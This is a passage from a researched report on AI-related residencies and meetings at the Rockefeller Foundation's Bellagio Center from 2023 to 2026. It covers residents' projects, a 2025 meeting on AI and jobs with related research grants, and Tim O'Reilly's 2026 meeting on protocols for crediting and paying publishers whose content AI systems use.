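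*Bellagio Residents Class of 2023* (Martin-Breen and Hoeflinger) counts 103 residents for that year, and another Rockefeller Foundation page gives the totals for 2024 and 2025. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) gives the figure for 2026 and the themes for 2027, and the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) gives the theme for 2026.

| Year of residency | Residents | Place of AI in the call or the class |
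|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103 | A separate track on governance and responsible use |
| 2024 | 110 | One part of a mixed group with health, equity and finance |
| 2025 | 105 | No theme of its own; the call mentioned "technology that supports humanity" |
| 2026 | 87 | Using AI to make progress on the UN Sustainable Development Goals |
| 2027 | Not yet announced | "Artificial Intelligence for Good" |

The Foundation's emphasis has moved from controlling AI to using it. In its 2022 call, it asked how to stop AI from deepening inequality, while in its call for 2026 it asked how AI could advance the UN's goals on matters such as poverty and health. The phrase "Artificial Intelligence for Good" is vague enough to cover both, and applicants may propose any topic, so people who work on governance can still get in.

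The Foundation doesn't seem to have published a count of AI projects. Its class lists for 2025 and 2026 give residents' names but not their projects. The 2025 list includes a Stuart Russell, for instance, without indicating whether he is the well-known AI researcher. At least five of the 103 residents in 2023 worked on AI, automated decisions or the data behind them.

### What residents worked on

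The Rockefeller Foundation disclaims residents' conclusions but wants credit for their progress. Applicants for 2027 had to write a one-sentence "Because of Bellagio" statement of what they would produce. They could also propose projects that were almost finished. Only makers of commercial films and similar media must explain why they could not do the work without the residency. For everyone else, a stay at Bellagio is evidence that the Foundation supported a project, but readers can infer little from it about whether the project needed that support.

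Dinkins's project in 2022, for example, was "Data Commons", an app to turn photographs and stories into data that communities could use. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Stephanie Dinkins on AI, Artistic Expression, and Making Criticism Count*, she argues that people whom AI represents badly should use and change it, because criticism alone won't make its owners act differently. She also objects to crude safety filters, asking how anyone can describe the history of racism with a system that refuses every use of a racist slur. In 2025 she opened a public AI laboratory in a Brooklyn plaza, and the arts organization More Art invited people to share their stories through an app. This sounds much like her Bellagio project, but More Art's summary doesn't mention the residency.

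In July 2023, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician, and Meredith Broussard, a data journalist, came to Bellagio to study audits of the algorithms that schools and universities use and to draft policy recommendations, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's profile of Broussard. Their project was the closest to ordinary policy work of any by the residents. Martin-Breen and Hoeflinger later wrote that the pair "developed standards" to protect students against bias, but didn't name a document or an institution that adopted the standards.

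Other 2023 residents wanted to reach a wider public. Kasia Chmielinski, a founder of the Data Nutrition Project, began writing a podcast about the unregulated use of data (the Rockefeller Foundation's *Kasia Chmielinski*). Gray had praised the project's labels for data sets in her interview. In October the investigative journalist Julia Angwin came to write *Remote Control*, a book about how automated decisions affect people. The Rockefeller Foundation's profile of Angwin describes the planned book but gives no publication date.

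There is less evidence about more recent residents. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher in the class of 2025, published *Prophecy*, a book about prediction and power, in April 2026. The Institute for Ethics in AI's announcement, *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*, doesn't connect the book with Bellagio, and she may have worked on something else there. Nathan C. Walker will spend part of a sabbatical at the Center in March 2027, and the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab says the Foundation chose him for his research on AI and human rights.

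### Payal Arora's return

Payal Arora, who had complained that American concerns dominated the 2019 meeting, returned as a resident in April 2023. Her project, "Algorithms for aspiration", was a book about how people in the Global South use social media creatively and how its algorithms affect them. She wrote half of it at the Center. According to her Wikipedia article, MIT Press published it in 2024 as *From Pessimism to Promise*.

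The book develops the complaint Arora made in 2019. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Payal Arora*, she says that Western books on AI dwell on destruction and oppression, while surveys in the Global South find high hopes for it. She calls people there "rational optimists", because those who want to control their future have no choice but to hope. For example, she says that officials in India could never afford to explain water management in 22 languages and thousands of dialects, but with AI they can. This gives people a reason to try the technology, though not to trust a particular system.

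The Foundation's own descriptions emphasize harm more. According to its profile, the book would show how organizations can "reduce algorithmic harm", and Martin-Breen and Hoeflinger credit Arora with policy and design recommendations for the same purpose. Arora had objected in 2019 to starting from harm, though the two aims are compatible and she may have described the project this way herself when she applied.

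Her fellow residents did influence the book's title. The original referred to the "privilege of pessimism", and she tried it on two Americans with opposite political views. One was excited by it and the other bristled, so she chose a milder title to keep readers' minds open. Arora fairly presents this as an example of the value of talking across political divides, but it also means that two Americans helped decide how to present a book about the Global South. The argument was her own, and she had already made much of it in the post she wrote after the 2019 meeting.

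## The meetings of 2025 and 2026 on jobs and on payment for content

After Schaake's meeting in 2023, the Bellagio Center hosted at least two more on AI, both about how people will earn a living as machines do more of the work. In October 2025 the Rockefeller Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, held a meeting there on jobs. In the spring of 2026 Tim O'Reilly returned with a group that wanted AI companies to credit and pay the people whose content they use.

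### Scenarios for work

Very little is public about the October meeting. Schmidt Sciences (2026) described it in one sentence of a press release about research grants. The meeting brought together "economists, AI companies and civic leaders" to develop scenarios of how AI might change work, to help governments and companies decide what to do. Schmidt Sciences named none of the guests, and neither funder appears to have published the scenarios.

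*The AI Economy and the American Worker* (2025), a set of unsigned notes that somebody posted online while preparing for the meeting, gives the meeting's title as "Scenarios and Solutions: Preparing for the AI Economy" and lists three goals: to agree on how AI is affecting American workers now, to explore scenarios for education, health care and the public sector, and to work out practical actions and a research plan. The writer sketches two futures. In one, AI mostly replaces workers, and the gains go to investors and a small elite of experts. In the other, AI lets nurses and other mid-level staff do work that now requires a specialist. There is no evidence that the meeting adopted either version. If the goals are accurate, the discussion was mainly about the United States.

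The research grants are much better documented. Schmidt Sciences awarded over $3 million to 19 studies of AI at work, selected from more than 300 applicants, with up to $200,000 for each. The reviewers included the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and David Autor. Many of the studies are randomized trials, in which researchers give an AI tool to randomly chosen workers or firms and compare them with others who don't have it. Such trials provide stronger evidence than a survey of companies that use AI, because those companies may already have been doing better.

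The studies vary a great deal in scale and method:

- Hyunjin Kim, of the business school INSEAD, is studying a randomized introduction of AI to more than 1.2 million businesses in Southeast Asia.
- Joseph Levine and Johanna Barop, doctoral candidates at Oxford, are giving poor communities in Sierra Leone access to an AI model by text message.
- Benjamin Manning, a doctoral candidate at MIT, is testing AI agents that represent job seekers and employers on the freelance site Upwork.
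- Simon Quach, of the University of Southern California, is using bank and credit card data to see how Uber and Lyft drivers respond to competition from driverless taxis.

At least six of the 19 studies take place in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, although most of the lead researchers work at American or European institutions.

Schmidt Sciences expects the results to inform the work on scenarios it is continuing with the Rockefeller Foundation and others. It doesn't say that the meeting led to the grants, and some of the studies were already under way when it funded them. Even good trials will answer only part of the question. Tim Köhler, of the University of Cape Town, is testing an AI career guide for unemployed young people in South Africa. If those who use it find work, they may have taken jobs that others would have got, and comparing them with young people who don't use it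 would not by itself reveal this. The trials will also run for up to two years, so some results will be about tools that employers have already replaced.

Two bigger projects on AI and jobs followed in the autumn of 2026. In September the Institute for Human Flourishing opened in India with backing from the Rockefeller Foundation, Schmidt Philanthropies and the Indian government, according to the foundation's *As World Leaders Gather at the UN*. The institute plans to test ways for people and AI to work together in real organizations and to publish every result, including failures. Its founders worry that entry-level jobs in computing and outsourced office work are disappearing, but they think India's larger risk is a missed opportunity, because nearly 90 percent of the country's workers are in the informal economy while investment in AI goes to large firms. Arora had made a similar point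 about opportunity in 2019.

In October more than 20 foundations launched All In for Jobs, a plan to raise $1 billion and connect 500,000 Americans with good jobs. The Rockefeller Foundation's *All In for Jobs Aims To Mobilize $1 Billion* (2026) reports over $800 million in commitments so far. The partners will work over five years in up to 250 communities, which they had not yet chosen, on practical obstacles such as childcare, transportation and training that doesn't lead to a job.

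Both projects share a subject and funders with the Bellagio meeting. But the Foundation doesn't appear to have attributed either project to the meeting, and it would have had reasons to support them anyway because it has a large program on American jobs.

### Why O'Reilly turned from disclosure to markets

O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss started the AI Disclosures Project in 2024 to work out what regulators should know about AI products. By early 2026 O'Reilly had largely given up on getting regulators to require the reports on operating metrics he had called for in 2023. In an essay for O'Reilly Media, his publishing company, he wrote that the "window was very short" when governments had an appetite for such rules.

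O'Reilly now puts more hope in protocols, the agreed rules by which computers exchange information. A web browser, for example, has to identify its type to a site before the site sends a page. He thinks this disclosure has a practical function, unlike a report that a company files with an agency. Protocols also affect who can compete. If every AI system connects to outside services in the same way, a small supplier can serve all of them instead of depending on one dominant company.

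The project applied this idea to content at its Bellagio meeting, from 27 April to 1 May 2026. A search engine sends readers to a publisher's site, where the publisher can show them advertisements or sell them a subscription. An AI assistant can read the same article and answer a reader's question from it, so the reader may never visit the site, though the publisher still has to pay for the article. Some publishers have responded by suing AI companies or blocking their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. O'Reilly thinks the companies provoked this response by disregarding intellectual property, but also that withholding information makes the market work worse for everyone.

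He has a direct interest in the matter. In 2025 his project published evidence that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly Media books without permission, and his company is looking for ways to sell its authors' knowledge to users of AI agents.

O'Reilly's model for a solution is YouTube's Content ID. Music companies wanted YouTube to remove videos that used their songs without permission. YouTube offered instead to help the companies earn money from those videos, and O'Reilly says the video makers, the music companies and Google all gained. YouTube could do this because it hosted the videos and its software could compare them with the companies' recordings. Nobody controls the whole web in that way, and a model trained on a thousand articles may not reproduce a recognizable passage from any of them.

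This makes it hard to know who owes what to whom. Nicole Immorlica, a computer scientist at Yale and Microsoft Research, opened the meeting's discussion of markets with a talk on mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field in the 1960s, recognized that people won't reliably reveal what they know unless it is in their interest. An AI company knows how often its product draws on a magazine, but if it pays by use, it has a reason to understate the number. The magazine has a reason to exaggerate how much its articles matter. A workable market would need rules that give both sides a reason to be honest, or records that an outsider can check.

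### From a question to a payment

The program of the AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Future Human+AI Economy* (2026) covered nearly every step that would have to follow when, for example, someone asks an AI agent which heat pump to buy and the best review is in a magazine that charges for access. Only parts of that process worked at the time.

1. **The agent finds the review.** It can connect to the magazine through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method that Anthropic introduced for linking AI systems to outside tools and information. MCP exists, and rival companies have adopted it. But the agent also has to choose this magazine over others, and its maker could favor a business partner. Alissa Cooper, a former chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, spoke about a neutral public index of the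 web that every company could use on equal terms. That was a proposal.
2. **It reads the magazine's preferences.** Websites have long used a small text file to tell crawlers where not to go, but its designers had search engines in mind. The Internet Architecture Board, or IAB, held a workshop in September 2024 on how publishers could express their wishes about AI. An IETF group formed in 2025 is writing a standard way to state, in a form that software can read, how AI developers may collect and use a work for training. A single lookup on behalf of a reader is a different use, so the magazine might need further terms for that.
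3. **It identifies itself.** Programs can already state a name when they request a page, but they can also state a false one. In their introduction to an essay on the agent economy by Rodriguez (2026), two weeks after the meeting, O'Reilly and Strauss listed agent identity among the things that still needed open standards. They also listed delegation, by which an agent could show that a person had authorized it to act.
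4. **It pays.** Mark Nottingham, who chairs the IETF group on AI preferences, has co-written a draft specification for charging crawlers at the moment they fetch a page. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, which its product manager Paul Farrow presented at Bellagio, is an actual business for supplying publishers' work to AI answer services. However, one company runs it, and that company also sells AI products that need the content. There are several competing or overlapping payment protocols. The Agentic AI Foundation, or AAIF, an industry consortium, describes four protocols for agents' purchases that each cover a different part of the transaction.
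5. **It passes on the credit.** The answer should tell the reader where the information came from, and the magazine should be able to trace its use. Alex Hancock, an engineer at the payments company Block, demonstrated an agent that obtained web content through MCP with attribution and payment. O'Reilly Media already has an answer service that cites its books and calculates authors' royalties, but there the publisher controls both the books and the service.

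The last step has a precedent in Crossref, where Geoffrey Bilder of MIT Press helped build services. Crossref keeps permanent identifiers for more than 180 million scholarly records so that publishers can link to one another's work. But scholars had a strong habit of citing sources long before Crossref, and AI companies have no such tradition.

The program also included a session on how much a piece of content is worth to a language model, led by an MIT-affiliated scholar whom the organizers don't name. The heat pump review is easy to price when an agent uses that one article to answer one question, but much harder to price when it is one of billions of documents in a model's training data.

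### Crawlers that ignore the terms

A crawler can read a publisher's preferences and still take the article. Nottingham has himself written about the voluntary nature of internet standards. Lucky Gunasekara, who gave a talk on scrapers (programs that copy sites in bulk), runs a project that monitors about 12,000 publishing and news sites and has identified more than 2,000 bots and scrapers. Not all of them are necessarily breaking rules, but a publisher can hardly negotiate with each one.

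O'Reilly proposes making the legitimate route more attractive than scraping. An AI company that pays might get cleaner text and fresher information, and avoid a lawsuit. MCP could help, since a service can offer some tools to everyone and more to subscribers. He also argues that officials can watch a protocol in operation, much as police watch a road for speeding.

Mike Linksvayer, of the software platform GitHub, compared the task to the web's move from HTTP to the encrypted HTTPS. Websites could stay with HTTP, but most switched after browsers began marking HTTP sites as insecure. Linksvayer spoke about a similar transition to a system of reputations and prices for agents. A site could then presumably give agents with a good record quick access and charge or refuse the rest.

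These answers are reasonable for large companies, which have reputations to protect and money that a court can take. They do much less about an anonymous scraper that pretends to be an ordinary reader. A publisher that tightens its defenses will also turn away some real readers and useful agents. The comparison with HTTPS is also a little too hopeful. A handful of browser makers could push websites toward encryption and had little reason to resist it, but the companies with the most influence over AI agents would have to pay.

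### Who designed the market

The meeting had 20 participants, one fewer than the AI Disclosures Project had announced. By main affiliation, about twelve came from companies or worked independently as software developers, five came from universities or affiliated institutions, and three came from nonprofits. Four worked at least partly for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. None of the 19 participants named by the organizers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although several were developing MCP with those companies' engineers.

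The group was well suited to writing protocols but less representative of the people it hoped would be paid for their content. O'Reilly and Bilder came from publishing, and Gunasekara's company works for news organizations, but nobody attended on behalf of a newspaper, a record company or a writers' union. One of the engineers is also a songwriter, and another has published poetry. Most participants had American affiliations, but Jacques Crémer, an economist whose work for the European Commission informed the EU's Digital Markets Act, came from Toulouse, and Nottingham lives in Melbourne. No participant had a main post at an institution in the Global South, though Strauss is a visiting professor in Johannesburg and helped start the research behind South Africa's national minimum wage.

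Arora's complaint about the 2019 guest list therefore applies again. The same problem could affect the system's design. If the system is built around subscriptions and large publishers, it may not suit someone who shares farming advice in a local language and has no paywall, lawyer or MCP server.

### What came out of it

The organizers had promised prototypes and contributions in the style of a "request for comments" (RFC), the format the IETF uses to publish its standards. The working groups had one morning to discuss what was missing and an hour after lunch to report back. This was enough time to choose problems and sketch solutions, but not to build much.

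The project completed a report for its donors on 20 May. In a June update in *The Architecture of Participation*, O'Reilly (2026) directed readers to the project's website for the talks, working group prototypes and other results. The meeting's page has slides from most of the talks, but it lists the prototypes and RFCs as still to come and doesn't give the groups' conclusions.

O'Reilly Media and the project next held a larger, informal gathering in Berkeley from 26 to 28 June. Strauss (2026) announced three initiatives there in *Where Does Intelligence Reside?*: a consortium to develop open standards for AI memory, a research network of economists on AI markets, and a marketplace for "skills", packaged instructions that teach an agent how to do a particular job. He didn't attribute any of them to Bellagio. The marketplace overlaps with the Bellagio program, which had three presentations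 on skills, including one on cards that would show a skill's quality. But O'Reilly had already put skills markets on his list of missing mechanisms before the Bellagio meeting. That meeting may have contributed more to the economists' network, since Immorlica and her colleague Markus Mobius both attended and the AI Disclosures Project was planning a meeting of economists with Microsoft Research.

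No listed talk was about AI memory, but the project has sought funding to work on it. Its Manifund request, *interoperable agent memory*, cites the Bellagio convening as part of the project's record but gives the wrong year. Each AI agent stores its history with a user in its own format, which makes it inconvenient to switch agents. The project has a working program that reads the histories of at least a dozen coding agents, converts them to one format and makes them searchable. It wants $30,000 to make the program reliable and draft a standard. Letting agents write to a shared memory as well would be harder, because somebody has to decide which agent may see or change what.

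Strauss's talk also connects this work to the question economists had discussed at Bellagio the previous October. He argues that a language model's knowledge is fixed once training ends, while markets keep producing new information through prices and people's choices, so AI companies need outside suppliers. If open protocols allow those suppliers to specialize, they can buy from one another and the market grows, as the car industry did with the help of Detroit's independent parts makers. He hopes people will find work in such a market but concedes that markets may not always need humans, citing a highly automated Nissan factory. Specialized suppliers could also be AI systems, in which case protocols might spread income among more companies without creating many jobs.

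O'Reilly applied the argument to countries in an essay on "AI sovereignty", which he published on 1 June and reissued with his update on the meeting. Many governments don't want to depend on a few American or Chinese companies for AI. O'Reilly sympathizes, but advises against each country building its own version of the leading models. He prefers a federation in which countries use shared protocols, hold AI accountable to their own institutions and develop systems for problems that the global market neglects. His example is Brazil, which is building the capacity to make its own vaccines without trying to compete with Pfizer on new drugs.

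This partly answers a question Lemos left open in 2023 about what a small country could do on its own. It also addresses the poorer countries left off the Bellagio guest list. But O'Reilly admits that open models aren't enough if they run on "three companies' servers", and data centers can cost tens of billions of dollars. He calls for public investment and for software that would divide tasks between local models and large remote ones. Many governments could afford the software but not the data centers, so they would still depend on foreign companies for the most demanding work.
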